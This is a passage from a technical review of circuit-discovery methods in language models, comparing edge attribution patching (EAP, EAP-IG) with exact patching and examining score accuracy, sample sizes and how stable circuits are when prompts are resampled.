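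EAP can miss the compensation entirely. Suppose a head contributes 1 to the metric on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. A backup is inactive until the head's contribution falls below 0.5, then increases steadily and adds 0.7 when the head contributes nothing. Corrupting the head therefore lowers the metric by exactly 0.3, from 1 to 0.7. EAP predicts a drop of 1 because the backup is inactive on the clean prompt and has no gradient there. Averaging the gradient along the head's path gives 0.3, because the second half of the path includes the backup's response.

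EAP's score differs from the exact effect by 0.7, but it correctly measures what the head contributes in the unmodified model. Which is more useful depends on whether the researcher wants to know what the head normally does or what would happen without it.

Compensation can also occur inside a single attention head. If two words carry the same information and the head attends to both, reducing the softmax input for one shifts weight to the other and leaves the output almost unchanged. Neither word then appears important on its own. GIM, the method in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), adjusts the backward pass to account for such interactions. Among other changes, it computes the softmax gradient at a temperature of 2, by first halving the softmax inputs. This gives other words more weight and makes the gradient less likely to vanish.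 GIM can therefore give credit to components that have little effect when patched one at a time, so its scores may lead to better circuits without being closer to the exact patching effects.

### EAP and EAP-IG against exact patching

Hanna and colleagues ran exact patching on every edge of GPT-2 small for six tasks and compared the results with EAP and EAP-IG scores. EAP-IG's average errors were generally slightly smaller than EAP's, but the difference was tiny compared with the errors themselves.

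EAP-IG's scores had a Pearson correlation above 0.8 with the exact effects on every task, and EAP's correlation was always lower. Correlation can improve without a large fall in error because Pearson correlation ignores scale. If every score were exactly three quarters of the true effect, the correlation would be 1. Pearson correlation also depends heavily on the few edges with large effects.

Hanna and colleagues also compared the rankings using Kendall correlation, which measures how often two rankings put a pair of edges in the same order. By this measure, however, EAP agreed with exact patching better than EAP-IG did. They give the result little weight because most edges barely matter and their order has no bearing on a small circuit. Among the top-ranked edges, EAP-IG shared more with exact patching than EAP did, but only up to about the top 50.

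Scores can match exact patching well on average and still be wrong about an important edge, as in the subject-verb agreement task. Exact patching and EAP-IG both give a high score to the edge from the input embeddings to MLP 0, the model's first MLP layer. EAP does not, and its circuit is completely unfaithful until it contains 1,000 edges, about 3% of the model's edges. At 100 and 200 edges, EAP selects so many heads with no connection to the input that nothing remains after pruning. At around 250 edges, EAP's circuit overlaps with the exact patching circuit about as much as EAP-IG's does, yet only EAP-IG's is faithful. Hanna and colleagues think the missing edge to MLP 0 is the likely reason.

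On IOI, circuits from exact patching quickly passed a faithfulness of 0.8, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6. This gap appeared when the methods used the logit difference but not when they used KL divergence. On Capital-Country, EAP-IG circuits were more faithful than EAP circuits by at least 0.2 at every circuit size.

More accurate scores don't always produce more faithful circuits. In the hypernymy task, the model reads a phrase such as "diamonds, and other" and has to name the category. EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges, but exact patching did not. Hanna and colleagues suspect that EAP-IG may have left out heads that work against the right answer. Omitting them would raise the circuit's performance but give a less complete account of the model. Faithfulness is therefore only indirect evidence of the scores' accuracy, but for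 larger models it is often all that is available. When they repeated the study on GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, they left out exact patching because it took too much compute.

### Stable but wrong on models with known circuits

InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers that researchers trained to contain circuits they had specified in advance, so a method's mistakes can be counted without a reference method. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested EAP, EAP-IG and their own method, CircuitLasso, on 16 of these models. CircuitLasso predicts later activations from earlier ones by sparse regression and uses no backward passes through the model. The table gives averages per model over three runs.

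| Method | False edges | Missed edges | Selected edges that are correct | True edges found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.85 | 2.23 | 51% | 30% |
| EAP-IG | 0.54 | 1.65 | 85% | 49% |
| CircuitLasso | 0.44 | 1.90 | 71% | 40% |

Most edges that EAP-IG selects are real, but it misses about half of the real edges. It did not recover the complete circuit in any of the 16 models.

The errors were also highly repeatable. With EAP-IG, the total number of errors was the same in all three runs for 15 of the 16 models, even though each run used a new random seed and a new sample of prompts. For 11 models, the total was constant for all three methods. In the clearest failure, EAP-IG missed all three of a model's true edges and added two false ones in every run. Checking only whether the results changed between runs would not have revealed these errors.

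Some of these errors may not come from the gradient approximation. Nine of the models have only two true edges, and EAP-IG missed exactly one of the two in each. In seven of those nine, CircuitLasso also missed exactly one, although it scores edges in a completely different way. This pattern suggests that the cut-off for selecting edges, or the way the benchmark counts them, may be partly responsible. Exact patching with the same selection rule would help separate these causes, but Yin and colleagues did not include it.

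### Why EAP-IG leads one benchmark and fails another test

*MIB* (2025), which introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, provides the main evidence in favour of EAP-IG. The benchmark tests circuit discovery on larger models and on IOI and other tasks, such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. One of its two measures, the circuit performance ratio (CPR), is the area under a curve that plots faithfulness against circuit size. Averaged over 11 combinations of model and task, CPR is 0.93 for EAP, 1.30 for EAP-IG (activations) and 1.56 for EAP-IG (inputs), which beats EAP on all 11.

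These numbers measure circuit performance, and a high CPR doesn't require accurate scores. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, explain that the benchmark ranks edges by signed score when it computes CPR, so the circuit includes edges that help the task and leaves out those that hinder it. Such a circuit can outperform the full model, which is why CPR can exceed 1. EAP-IG (inputs) reaches 3.20 on one combination. For the other measure, circuit-model distance (CMD), the benchmark ranks edges by absolute score and penalises performance either above or below the full model's.

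Bayat Makou and colleagues got a much less favourable result with Pythia models. Their task was to copy a word from a random sequence. The model is given five words followed by a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and has to produce the target. They compared EAP-IG with ACDC, an older method that uses exact patching. ACDC starts with the whole graph and tests one edge at a time, removing the edge if patching it keeps the output distribution within a set distance of the full model's. Removed edges stay removed during later tests, so ACDC takes some interactions between edges into account.

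On the four models with 160 million parameters or more, EAP-IG's circuits recovered 2 to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC's circuits with the same number of edges recovered 79 to 99%. In the largest model, Pythia-1.4B, EAP-IG's circuits gave the right word 2% of the time and ACDC's 88%. With five times as many edges, EAP-IG's circuits reached 60%.

Several differences in the evaluations could explain the contrast:

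- **Selection rule.** Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the highest-scoring edges regardless of whether they connected to one another. MIB's greedy search works backwards from the output and produces a connected circuit.
- **Circuit size.** They fixed the size at one where ACDC performed well, having chosen ACDC's threshold partly on the basis of accuracy. MIB combines results over a range of sizes, so a method can do well overall even if its smallest circuits fail.
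- **Measure of success.** They counted an answer as correct only if the right word ranked first in the whole vocabulary. MIB measures faithfulness on the task metric. If that metric is a logit difference, a circuit can preserve the gap between the right and wrong answers while ranking some third word above both.

The models and tasks also differed, and no experiment has varied these factors one at a time. The comparison with ACDC therefore shows that ranking edges by EAP-IG and keeping the top ones can fail badly, but it doesn't show how much of the failure comes from inaccurate scores. Selecting edges the same way with exact patching scores might have failed too. Hanna and colleagues warn that scoring each edge separately may produce worse circuits than ACDC even when the scores are exact.

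Nikankin and colleagues tried to improve the selection instead, replacing MIB's greedy search with integer linear programming, which finds the connected circuit with the highest total score. In early experiments, this raised the total score considerably, but the circuits were not much more faithful. On the validation data for IOI, CMD (lower is better) improved from 0.041 to 0.037 in GPT-2 small and worsened from 0.056 to 0.065 in Gemma-2. Nikankin and colleagues take this as a sign that EAP-IG scores differ from the true importance of edges. That is plausible, but the effects of edges don't add up exactly, so the circuit with the highest total of exact effects might not be the most faithful either.

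### What complete and linear scores cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It applies to methods, such as integrated gradients, whose scores for a model's input features are complete and linear. Scores are complete if they add up to the total change in output, and linear if each feature's score for the sum of two models is the sum of its scores for the two models.

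The theorem covers questions about how a model behaves near an input, such as whether slightly increasing a feature would raise or lower the output. It assumes that the model could be any member of a sufficiently rich class, such as piecewise linear functions with enough pieces, which ReLU networks can represent. For some of these questions, no rule that relies on the scores can do better than guessing in the worst case. The rule's lowest rate of correct answers when the answer is "yes" and its lowest rate when the answer is "no" add up to at most 1, a total that tossing a coin also achieves.

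A model with one feature shows why. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. One function rises steadily from 0 to 1 between them, while another rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point and then falls to 1. Completeness requires a score of 1 for the feature in both cases. If both functions continue in the same direction past the input, a small increase in the feature would raise the first function's output and lower the second's. The score depends only on the function's values at the baseline and the input, so it gives no information about the slope at the input. Linearity helps extend the argument to models with many features.

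The theorem is only a limited objection to circuit discovery, because circuit discovery estimates a different quantity. An exact patching effect compares a component's clean activation with its corrupted one, similar to comparing the two ends of the path in this example. Setting the feature back to 0 lowers the output of either function by 1, which matches the score. The theorem also doesn't cover EAP and EAP-IG (inputs) when they are used to score hidden components, since their scores need not add up to the total change in the metric. Finally, a worst case over a rich class of functions doesn't show how often the problem arises in trained transformers.

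The result matters more when a researcher uses a score to answer a different question. For example, a head's score for a full swap between prompts may not predict the effect of making its output 10% stronger. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it, which can work better than a complicated attribution method.

A circuit's scores can be checked by exactly patching each selected edge. For 300 edges of GPT-2 small and 100 prompt pairs, this takes about 30,000 runs, less than 1% of the number needed to patch every edge. The check will expose selected edges that scored too high, but it can't find important edges that were left out because they scored too low. Kramár and colleagues provide a separate statistical bound for those missed edges.

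## How much does a score vary between prompts, and how many prompts are enough?

Exact patching also shows how much an edge's effect changes from one prompt pair to the next. Méloux and colleagues measured this in GPT-2 small on Greater-Than and IOI. For each edge, they calculated the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of the effect across pairs divided by the absolute value of its mean. The CV was often close to 0.5 for exact effects and often above 1 for EAP scores.

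If an edge's effects followed a normal distribution, about 2% of prompt pairs would have an effect of the opposite sign to the average at a CV of 0.5, and about 16% would at a CV of 1. A single pair therefore gives a poor estimate of an edge's average EAP score.

In Méloux and colleagues' measurements, EAP scores generally had a smaller standard deviation than the exact effects, but their CV was higher because their mean shrank proportionally more. Méloux and colleagues attribute the higher CV to approximation noise that EAP adds to the natural variation in effects. The measurements don't fit that explanation well, because random noise unrelated to the exact effects would raise the standard deviation and leave the mean roughly unchanged.

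Shrinking every effect by the same factor would leave the CV unchanged, so EAP must underestimate effects proportionally more on some prompts than on others. Suppose an edge has an exact effect of 0.5 on half the pairs and 1.5 on the rest, giving a mean of 1, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a CV of 0.5. If EAP gives these pairs scores of 0 and 0.8, the mean and standard deviation both fall to 0.4, and the CV rises to 1. Saturation could produce this pattern, since an attention head may be saturated on only some prompts.

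The CV can also be high because the mean is close to zero. An edge with a mean of 0.0001 and a standard deviation of 0.001 has a CV of 10, but it hardly affects the output on any prompt. Near-zero scores are common. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), half of all components had EAP-IG scores within 0.0003 of zero when the method measured restoration, while the highest scores were about 1.2. A high CV is more worrying for an edge near the top of the ranking than for one that no selection rule would keep.

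### Averaging over many prompts

Méloux and colleagues say that EAP's signal-to-noise ratio (the mean divided by the standard deviation) is often below 1, which is equivalent to a CV above 1. They infer that finding stable circuits from a finite sample is "statistically precarious". But their ratio describes a single prompt pair, and researchers select edges by averages over many pairs.

The standard error of an average score is the standard deviation divided by √n, where n is the number of independent prompt pairs. As a fraction of the mean, it is CV/√n, where CV (the coefficient of variation) is the standard deviation divided by the mean. With a CV of 1 and 100 pairs, the standard error is 10% of the mean, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 20% of the mean on either side. An edge's score can therefore vary greatly between prompts and still have a well-estimated average.

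Méloux and colleagues define the estimand as a population average, which is a fixed number. They also write that it is "not a constant but a random variable", which is true of the effect on a randomly drawn prompt pair but not of the average.

The formula requires independent prompts, and a large dataset can contain far fewer of these than its total number of prompts. For example, a researcher might generate 1,000 agreement prompts from 20 nouns, using each noun 50 times. If scores for prompts with the same noun have a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is 1,000/(1 + 49 × 0.1), or about 170. The standard error is then about 2.4 times what the formula gives for 1,000 prompts. Shared templates can cause the same problem.

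An average score has no sampling error when the prompts tested are the whole population. Kramár and colleagues built their 120 IOI pairs from every possible assignment of six names to three roles in one template, so the average has no sampling error if the claim is only about those pairs. If the claim is about IOI in general, the 120 pairs provide much less information than 120 independent prompts would, because they all use the same six names and the same template.

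### Putting two edges in order

A selection rule compares edges with one another, which can require much more data than estimating each average. Suppose edges A and B have mean scores of 1.05 and 1.00, and each has a standard deviation of 1, so both CVs are about 1. A researcher scores each edge on its own set of n independent prompts. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of √2/√n, and the true gap is 0.05. The gap reaches 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, when

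n = 2 × (1.96/0.05)² ≈ 3,070

With 100 prompts, the averages would put A and B in the wrong order about 36% of the time. This error rate falls to 13% with 1,000 prompts and 2.5% with 3,070. Even with 3,070 prompts, a significance test would detect the difference in only about half of studies. Detecting it in 80% would take about 6,280 prompts.

In practice, EAP and EAP-IG score every edge on the same prompts. This changes the calculation because the two edges' scores can rise and fall together. If A scores 0.6, 1.1 and 2.1 on three prompts and B scores 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0, both vary widely, but A is ahead by 0.1 each time. The relevant standard deviation is that of the difference on each prompt:

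σ²(A − B) = σ²(A) + σ²(B) − 2ρσ(A)σ(B)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two edges' scores across prompts. When both standard deviations are equal, this correlation multiplies the number of prompts needed by 1 − ρ, so 3,070 prompts become about 307 if ρ is 0.9 and about 4,610 if ρ is −0.5.

| Goal | CV = 0.5 | CV = 1 | CV = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error is 10% of the mean | 25 | 100 | 400 |
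| Standard error is 5% of the mean | 100 | 400 | 1,600 |
| 5% gap equals 1.96 standard errors, ρ = 0 | 770 | 3,070 | 12,300 |
| 5% gap equals 1.96 standard errors, ρ = 0.9 | 77 | 307 | 1,230 |

Some evidence suggests that the scores of important edges are positively correlated across prompts. Wu and colleagues compared prompts where the model's behaviour was strong with prompts where it was weak, measuring strength as the change in the output metric between the corrupted and clean prompt. The edges with the largest scores contributed much more when the behaviour was strong, while the contributions of minor edges changed little. They call this selective contribution scaling, and found the underlying trends in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on SVA, IOI and Greater-Than. If strong prompts raise the scores of all the main edges together, scoring those edges on the same prompts makes them easier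 to rank.

This evidence is indirect because it concerns the overall distribution of scores on each prompt, not the correlation between particular edges. Some pairs of edges could be negatively correlated. For example, two heads might copy the same name to the output, with one contributing most of the effect on some prompts and the other on the rest. A researcher can check this with almost no extra computation by subtracting one edge's score from the other's on every prompt and calculating the standard error of those differences.

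Compute rarely limits the sample size, since EAP can score every edge of GPT-2 small on 3,070 prompt pairs in about 9,200 passes. Having few distinct examples, as in the Capital-Country task, is a more serious limit.

### Edges near the cut-off

Most ranking errors don't change which edges are in the circuit. If a selection rule keeps the top 200 edges, an edge is included whether it ranks 5th or 15th, but a small error can exclude an edge by moving it from 195th to 205th.

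Scores near the cut-off may differ by much less than 5%. Suppose an edge's score is inversely proportional to its rank. The 200th and 201st edges then differ by only 0.5%. The number of prompts needed to separate two edges is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between their scores, so this gap requires 100 times as many prompts as a 5% gap, or about 307,000 if the scores are uncorrelated and 30,700 if their correlation is 0.9.

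Collecting that many prompts would rarely be worthwhile, since swapping edges with nearly equal effects will usually change the circuit's performance very little. The uncertainty matters more when a researcher interprets the list, such as by claiming that edge 200 belongs to the mechanism and edge 201 does not. With 1,000 prompts and a CV of 1, edges can't be statistically distinguished if their scores differ by less than about 9% and are uncorrelated, or by less than about 3% if the correlation is 0.9.

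The number of prompts needed therefore depends on how the scores are spread out, and can be small. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) describes a method that scores a language model's parameters and selects 10,000 to fine-tune. On a set of maths problems, the selection from 50 examples shared about 98 to 99% of its parameters with the selection from 100 in three Qwen2.5 models. With the same scoring rule, even 10 examples gave 92 to 97%. If the smaller sets were part of the 100, the selections would share data and these figures would overstate how well independent samples agree. The method also selects parameters instead of edges, so 50 examples may not be enough for a circuit.

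*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports a less favourable result for vision transformers. Circuits from repeated runs overlapped more as the sample grew from 8 to 128 images, but even at 128, only about a third of edges appeared in at least 90% of runs. The experiment used exact patching, so EAP's approximation error can't explain the variation.

More prompts also can't correct a ranking error caused by bias. *When Attribution Patching Lies* gives an example from IOI in GPT-2, with a cut-off of 20 attention heads. Exact patching ranks head 4.11 7th, but attribution patching underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks it 27th, which wrongly excludes it.

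### Scores that change sign

Sampling error can also change whether an edge appears to help or harm the task. Nikankin and colleagues computed EAP-IG scores on 10 samples of data and checked whether each edge's score kept the same sign, where a positive score means that the edge helps the task. The score was positive in at least one sample and negative in another for 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 on IOI and 6.5% of edges in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions. They counted only edges whose average score was more than 0.000001 from zero.

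Each of these scores appears to be an average over a subset of the data, so the figures don't show how often an edge's effect changes sign from one prompt to the next. Those changes could be much more frequent than sign changes between the averages.

Most edges that change sign probably have true means within about two standard errors of zero. If the 10 averages are independent and normally distributed, the chance of seeing both signs is 82% for an edge whose true mean is one standard error from zero, 21% at two standard errors, and 1.3% at three.

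Many of these edges may have little effect on the task. The threshold of 0.000001 excludes very few edges with small scores if the score distribution resembles the one in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. Edges with averages near zero are unlikely to reach the top few hundred in a ranking of 32,491. The 9.1% figure covers the whole graph, and it would be more worrying if it described the edges in a finished circuit.

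Nikankin and colleagues suggest that an edge's score may be noisy if its sign is unstable, and they use the bootstrap to filter out such edges. But the sign can also be unstable because large effects cancel across prompts, leaving an average near zero.

Kramár and colleagues define a cancellation ratio that distinguishes these cases. For a component with exact effects I on a set of prompt pairs, it is:

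1 − |Σ I| / Σ |I|

The ratio is 0 if all the effects have the same sign and 1 if the positive and negative effects cancel completely. A component that raises the metric by 1 on three quarters of pairs and lowers it by 1 on the rest has a ratio of 0.5. Kramár and colleagues report frequent cancellation across IOI prompts. A component whose effects are all tiny can also have a ratio near 1, so the ratio should be read alongside the average absolute effect.

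Averaging absolute scores, as Kramár and colleagues and Syed and colleagues do, keeps components whose effects have opposite signs on different prompts, but it also stops random variation from averaging out. If an edge's scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, their average absolute value is about 0.80 however many prompts the researcher uses. This edge would outrank one that helps by 0.7 on every prompt. The high rank may be deserved if the edge's effects vary between prompts, but the edge is a false positive if the variation comes from approximation error.

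### What averaging hides

Averages can also hide differences between edges whose effects never change sign. The table shows four hypothetical edges, where a positive score means that the edge's effect helps the task.

| Edge | Scores across prompt pairs | Mean | Median | Mean absolute score | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.5 on every pair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Occasional | 5 on 10% of pairs, 0 on the rest | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 |
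| Rare | 50 on 1% of pairs, 0 on the rest | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Mixed | 1 on 60% of pairs, −1 on 40% | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 4.9 |

The steady, occasional and rare edges have the same mean, so they tie in a ranking by average score, even though the rare edge is inactive on 99% of pairs.

The median gives the occasional and rare edges a score of 0 because they do nothing on most pairs. It gives the mixed edge a score of 1, even though that edge does harm on 40% of pairs. The median therefore estimates a typical effect, which can be very different from the average effect that Méloux and colleagues define as their target. For a symmetric distribution, the median and mean are the same, so the choice between them affects only precision. With normally distributed scores, the median needs about 57% more prompts than the mean for the same standard error. With the heavier-tailed Laplace distribution, it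 needs about half as many as the mean.

Other ways of combining scores make the preference between steady and occasional effects explicit. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) scores features (patterns in a model's activations) on several phrasings of the same fact. It discards any feature that moves in opposite directions on different phrasings, then combines the remaining scores Φ with a power mean, in which m is the number of prompts:

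((1/m) Σ Φ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

In this formula ρ is a chosen exponent, not a correlation. Setting ρ to ½ gives more weight to features that recur across phrasings. Applied directly to the scores in the table, it gives 0.5 for the steady edge, 0.05 for the occasional one and 0.005 for the rare one. Setting ρ to 2 gives more weight to features with a strong effect on any one phrasing, which reverses the order, and the same edges score 0.5, 1.58 and 5.

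Méloux and colleagues suggest penalising edges whose scores vary across the dataset. This would favour the steady edge over the other three, which makes sense if the aim is to find components that work the same way on every prompt. But the penalty could also remove an edge that is important for a minority of prompts. Comparing the edge's scores with features of the prompts, such as the position of a name, could show whether the variation follows a pattern.

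Rare, large effects also make the standard error unreliable. Bringing the standard error down to 10% of the mean takes about 900 prompt pairs for the occasional edge and 9,900 for the rare one, but a researcher may not be able to tell from a small sample that so many are needed. A random sample of 100 pairs has a 37% chance of containing none on which the rare edge is active, in which case the average score and its standard error would both be 0.

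## Does the circuit change when the prompts are drawn again?

A standard error describes a single score, but most papers report a circuit. Researchers can test how much the circuit depends on the sample by drawing new prompts, repeating the analysis and counting the edges that the two circuits share. In some studies the circuit barely changes, while in others most of its edges change. The number of prompts and the rule for selecting edges from their scores probably explain much of the difference.

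### Measuring overlap

The usual measure is the Jaccard index, also called intersection over union (IoU). For two circuits with edge sets E₁ and E₂:

J = |E₁ ∩ E₂| / |E₁ ∪ E₂|

The Jaccard index of two circuits is the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one. Suppose two circuits have 30 edges each and share 24. Each has 6 edges that the other lacks, so there are 24 + 6 + 6 = 36 different edges, and the index is 24/36, or 0.67.

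The index is lower than the share of edges in common, which here is 80%, because each replaced edge removes one from the overlap and adds one to the total. Circuits of equal size share two thirds of their edges at an index of 0.5 and 89% at an index of 0.8.

A difference in size also lowers the index. If a 20-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 30-edge one, the index is again 0.67. If a 7-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 100-edge one, the index is 0.07.

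In a small circuit, replacing even one edge lowers the Jaccard index substantially. With seven edges, replacing one gives 6/8 = 0.75, which is already below the 0.8 guideline that Méloux and colleagues propose. Replacing two gives 0.56, and replacing three gives 0.40.

Two circuits chosen at random would overlap very little. If each contains a fraction p of the model's edges, their expected Jaccard index is about p/(2 − p). That is 0.0005 for circuits with 30 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, and 0.10 for circuits with 6,000 edges, the largest size that Wu and colleagues tried on IOI in that model. Overlap can therefore rise with circuit size even if the scores are no more reliable.

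Random selection from all edges is an easy baseline to beat, because most edges score near zero on any sample. When Méloux and colleagues produced 330 circuits in GPT-2 small under varied settings, only 464 edges appeared in any of them. Two random sets of 30 edges from those 464 would have a Jaccard index of about 0.03. An index of 0.4 between small circuits is far above that, so the scores contain some repeatable information, but each circuit still lacks more than 40% of the other's edges.

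### How small score changes alter a circuit

A cut-off can turn a tiny change in scores into a visible change in the circuit. Suppose six edges score 0.90, 0.62, 0.41, 0.31, 0.30 and 0.29 on the first sample, and the circuit keeps the top four. On the second sample, the fourth edge drops to 0.30, the fifth rises to 0.31, and the rest stay the same. No score has moved by more than 0.01, but the fifth edge replaces the fourth, and the Jaccard index between the two circuits is 3/5 = 0.6.

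A simple model shows how much overlap to expect from sampling error alone. Assume that scores are inversely proportional to rank, as in the earlier example of edges near the cut-off, and that the errors of different edges are independent. Let δ be the standard error as a fraction of the mean score. Two circuits of the same size, from two independent samples, then share a fraction of their edges equal to about

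2Φ(−δ/√2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The circuit's size drops out of the formula. A larger circuit has more edges near its cut-off, but they make up the same proportion of the total.

| Standard error as a share of the mean | Prompts needed if CV = 1 | Edges shared | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1,000 | 98% | 0.96 |
| 10% | 100 | 94% | 0.89 |
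| 20% | 25 | 89% | 0.80 |
| 50% | 4 | 72% | 0.57 |

These figures are only a guide. Overlap will be higher if scores fall more steeply with rank, or if the errors of different edges rise and fall together. It will be lower if the edges near the cut-off have a CV well above 1, which is plausible because their means are smaller. With a CV of 5, for instance, 100 prompts would give a standard error of 50% of the mean and an index of 0.57.

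Rules that require a connected circuit can magnify the change. Suppose a route from the input to the logits runs through four edges, and a small change in score pushes one of them below the cut-off. If no other selected edge bridges the gap, pruning also removes the other three because they no longer connect the input to the logits, and the circuit loses four edges instead of one.

### Redrawing prompts for GPT-2 and Llama

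Méloux and colleagues ran the most cited test of resampling. They applied EAP-IG to GPT-2 small and to Meta's base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a larger language model. The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than and their simplified version of SVA.

One test drew new datasets with replacement from an existing one (the bootstrap), another generated entirely new datasets, and a third paraphrased the prompts. The mean Jaccard index between circuits was 0.561 for the bootstrap, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. The mean circuit error, or rate of disagreement with the full model, was 0.440 for the bootstrap, 0.300 for new datasets and 0.150 for paraphrases.

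Méloux and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is highly sensitive to the data sample. Their appendix gives results for each model and task, and these make the averages look quite different. Each entry below is the mean Jaccard index, with the mean circuit error in brackets.

| Model and task | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, Greater-Than | 0.42 (0.21) | 0.74 (0.24) | 0.64 (0.22) |
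| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Greater-Than | 0.33 (0.21) | 0.51 (0.18) | 0.85 (0.17) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.39 (0.66) | 0.86 (0.15) | 0.88 (0.16) |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, IOI | 0.34 (0.69) | 0.76 (0.22) | 0.74 (0.18) |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 (0.11) | 0.88 (0.03) | 0.89 (0.01) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, SVA | 0.66 (0.80) | 0.80 (0.77) | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, SVA | 0.69 (0.75) | 0.77 (0.74) | – |
| GPT-2 small, SVA | 1.00 (0.08) | 1.00 (0.06) | – |

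Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the SVA prompts, so the paraphrase average covers five combinations of model and task, while the bootstrap and new-dataset averages cover eight. (The appendix has no results for GPT-2 on Greater-Than.) On the five combinations that all three tests share, the mean overlap is 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases.

The errors change more. Over the same five combinations, the mean error is 0.16 for new datasets and 0.15 for paraphrases, whereas the published average for paraphrases is about half that for new datasets. The gap between the published averages comes almost entirely from SVA, where the Llama circuits disagree with the full model on about three quarters of prompts.

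#### One-edge and seven-edge circuits

GPT-2's perfect overlap on SVA is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because the circuit has only one edge under the default settings. To connect the input to the output, that edge must run directly from the embeddings to the logits. Each prompt is "The" followed by a noun. Because the noun comes last, its embedding can affect the choice of verb without any attention head moving information between words.

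In the October 2025 version of the paper, selection starts with the 30 edges that have the largest absolute scores and adds more, up to 2,000, until they connect the input to the output. Since the final circuit has one edge, pruning must have removed the others. The index of 1.00 therefore shows that the direct edge was selected in every run, but not whether the other high-scoring edges were the same. Without this case, the mean overlap falls to 0.50 for the bootstrap and 0.76 for new datasets.

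The table of circuit sizes also lists a KL divergence of 0 for the one-edge circuit, which would mean its output probabilities are identical to the full model's. But the circuit gives a different answer from the full model on 6% of prompts, so the two figures can't both be exact.

The Llama circuits for IOI are also tiny, with seven edges under the default settings. At that size, the bootstrap overlap of 0.39 for Llama-3.2-1B corresponds to replacing about three edges. The overlap varied widely between pairs of circuits, with a standard deviation of 0.33.

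These circuits disagree with the full model on about two thirds of prompts, so they don't explain its behaviour even on the original data. Their instability is evidence of what EAP-IG and this selection rule do when they fail to find a good circuit, but only weak evidence of how stable a faithful circuit would be. By contrast, the SVA circuits in Llama-3.2-1B have an overlap of 0.80 on new datasets but an error of 0.77, so the method finds much the same inadequate circuit each time.

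Méloux and colleagues also suggest that circuits are less stable in larger models than in GPT-2, but on the IOI task most of the apparent effect of model size comes from the bootstrap results, which have problems of their own. Under the bootstrap, GPT-2 scores 0.67 and the Llama models score 0.39 and 0.34. On new datasets, GPT-2 scores 0.88 and the base Llama model 0.86, and on paraphrases they score 0.89 and 0.88.

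### Why did the bootstrap give the lowest overlap?

In theory, bootstrap datasets and new datasets of the same size should produce similar overlap. Suppose an edge's score has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, and each dataset has 100 prompts. The difference between the averages of two new datasets has a standard deviation of √2/√100, or about 0.141. For two bootstrap datasets, it is almost the same, because the bootstrap uses the sample's standard deviation in place of the population's.

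Two bootstrap datasets have many prompts in common, because each contains about 63% of the original prompts, some of them two or more times. The repeated prompts count more heavily in the average, and this uneven weighting makes the average vary about as much as it would if new prompts were drawn.

The bootstrap overlap was lower in seven of the eight combinations and equal in the eighth, where both were 1. If anything, it should have been higher, because generated prompts often share nouns or sentence frames, and redrawing individual prompts misses the variation that comes from choosing a new set of nouns. The likely explanation is that the bootstrap datasets came from different data, were smaller, or both.

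#### Different data

The errors on IOI are strong evidence that the bootstrap and the new datasets drew on different data. For Llama-3.2-1B, the mean circuit error is 0.66 with the bootstrap and 0.15 with new datasets. Redrawing prompts makes the error fluctuate, but it shouldn't change the average this much. Even with only 90 prompts, the gap of 0.51 would be about ten times the standard error of either mean.

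The October 2025 version lists two sources for the IOI prompts, a dataset from Hanna and colleagues and a generator by Wang and colleagues. Probably, the bootstrap resampled the dataset and the generator supplied the new prompts. Another table in the paper supports this, because the default method's IOI errors on what Méloux and colleagues call the base dataset nearly match the bootstrap errors. The base errors are 0.65 for Llama-3.2-1B, 0.69 for the instruction-tuned version and 0.11 for GPT-2, and the bootstrap errors are 0.66, 0.69 and 0.11.

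For SVA, the paper names only one source, a generator, and the errors on bootstrapped and new datasets are close for all three models. They are also close for Greater-Than, even though it has two sources, like IOI. The two kinds of dataset therefore seem to differ most on IOI, which also has the largest gap in overlap.

#### Smaller datasets

Different data can't easily explain the lower bootstrap overlap on SVA, but smaller datasets could. Méloux and colleagues don't state how many prompts each dataset contained. Their tables nevertheless allow a rough estimate, because they include the variance of the circuit error between runs. If a fixed circuit gives the wrong answer with probability p on each of n independent prompts, its measured error has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Rearranging gives

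n ≈ p(1 − p) / variance

GPT-2 on SVA is the clearest case because every run found the same circuit. The error still varied, so the prompts used to evaluate the circuit must have changed from run to run. The number of evaluation prompts can be estimated as p(1 − p) divided by the variance, where p is the error rate. This gives about 147 prompts for the bootstrap (p = 0.08, variance = 0.0005) and about 259 for new datasets (p = 0.06, variance = 0.000218).

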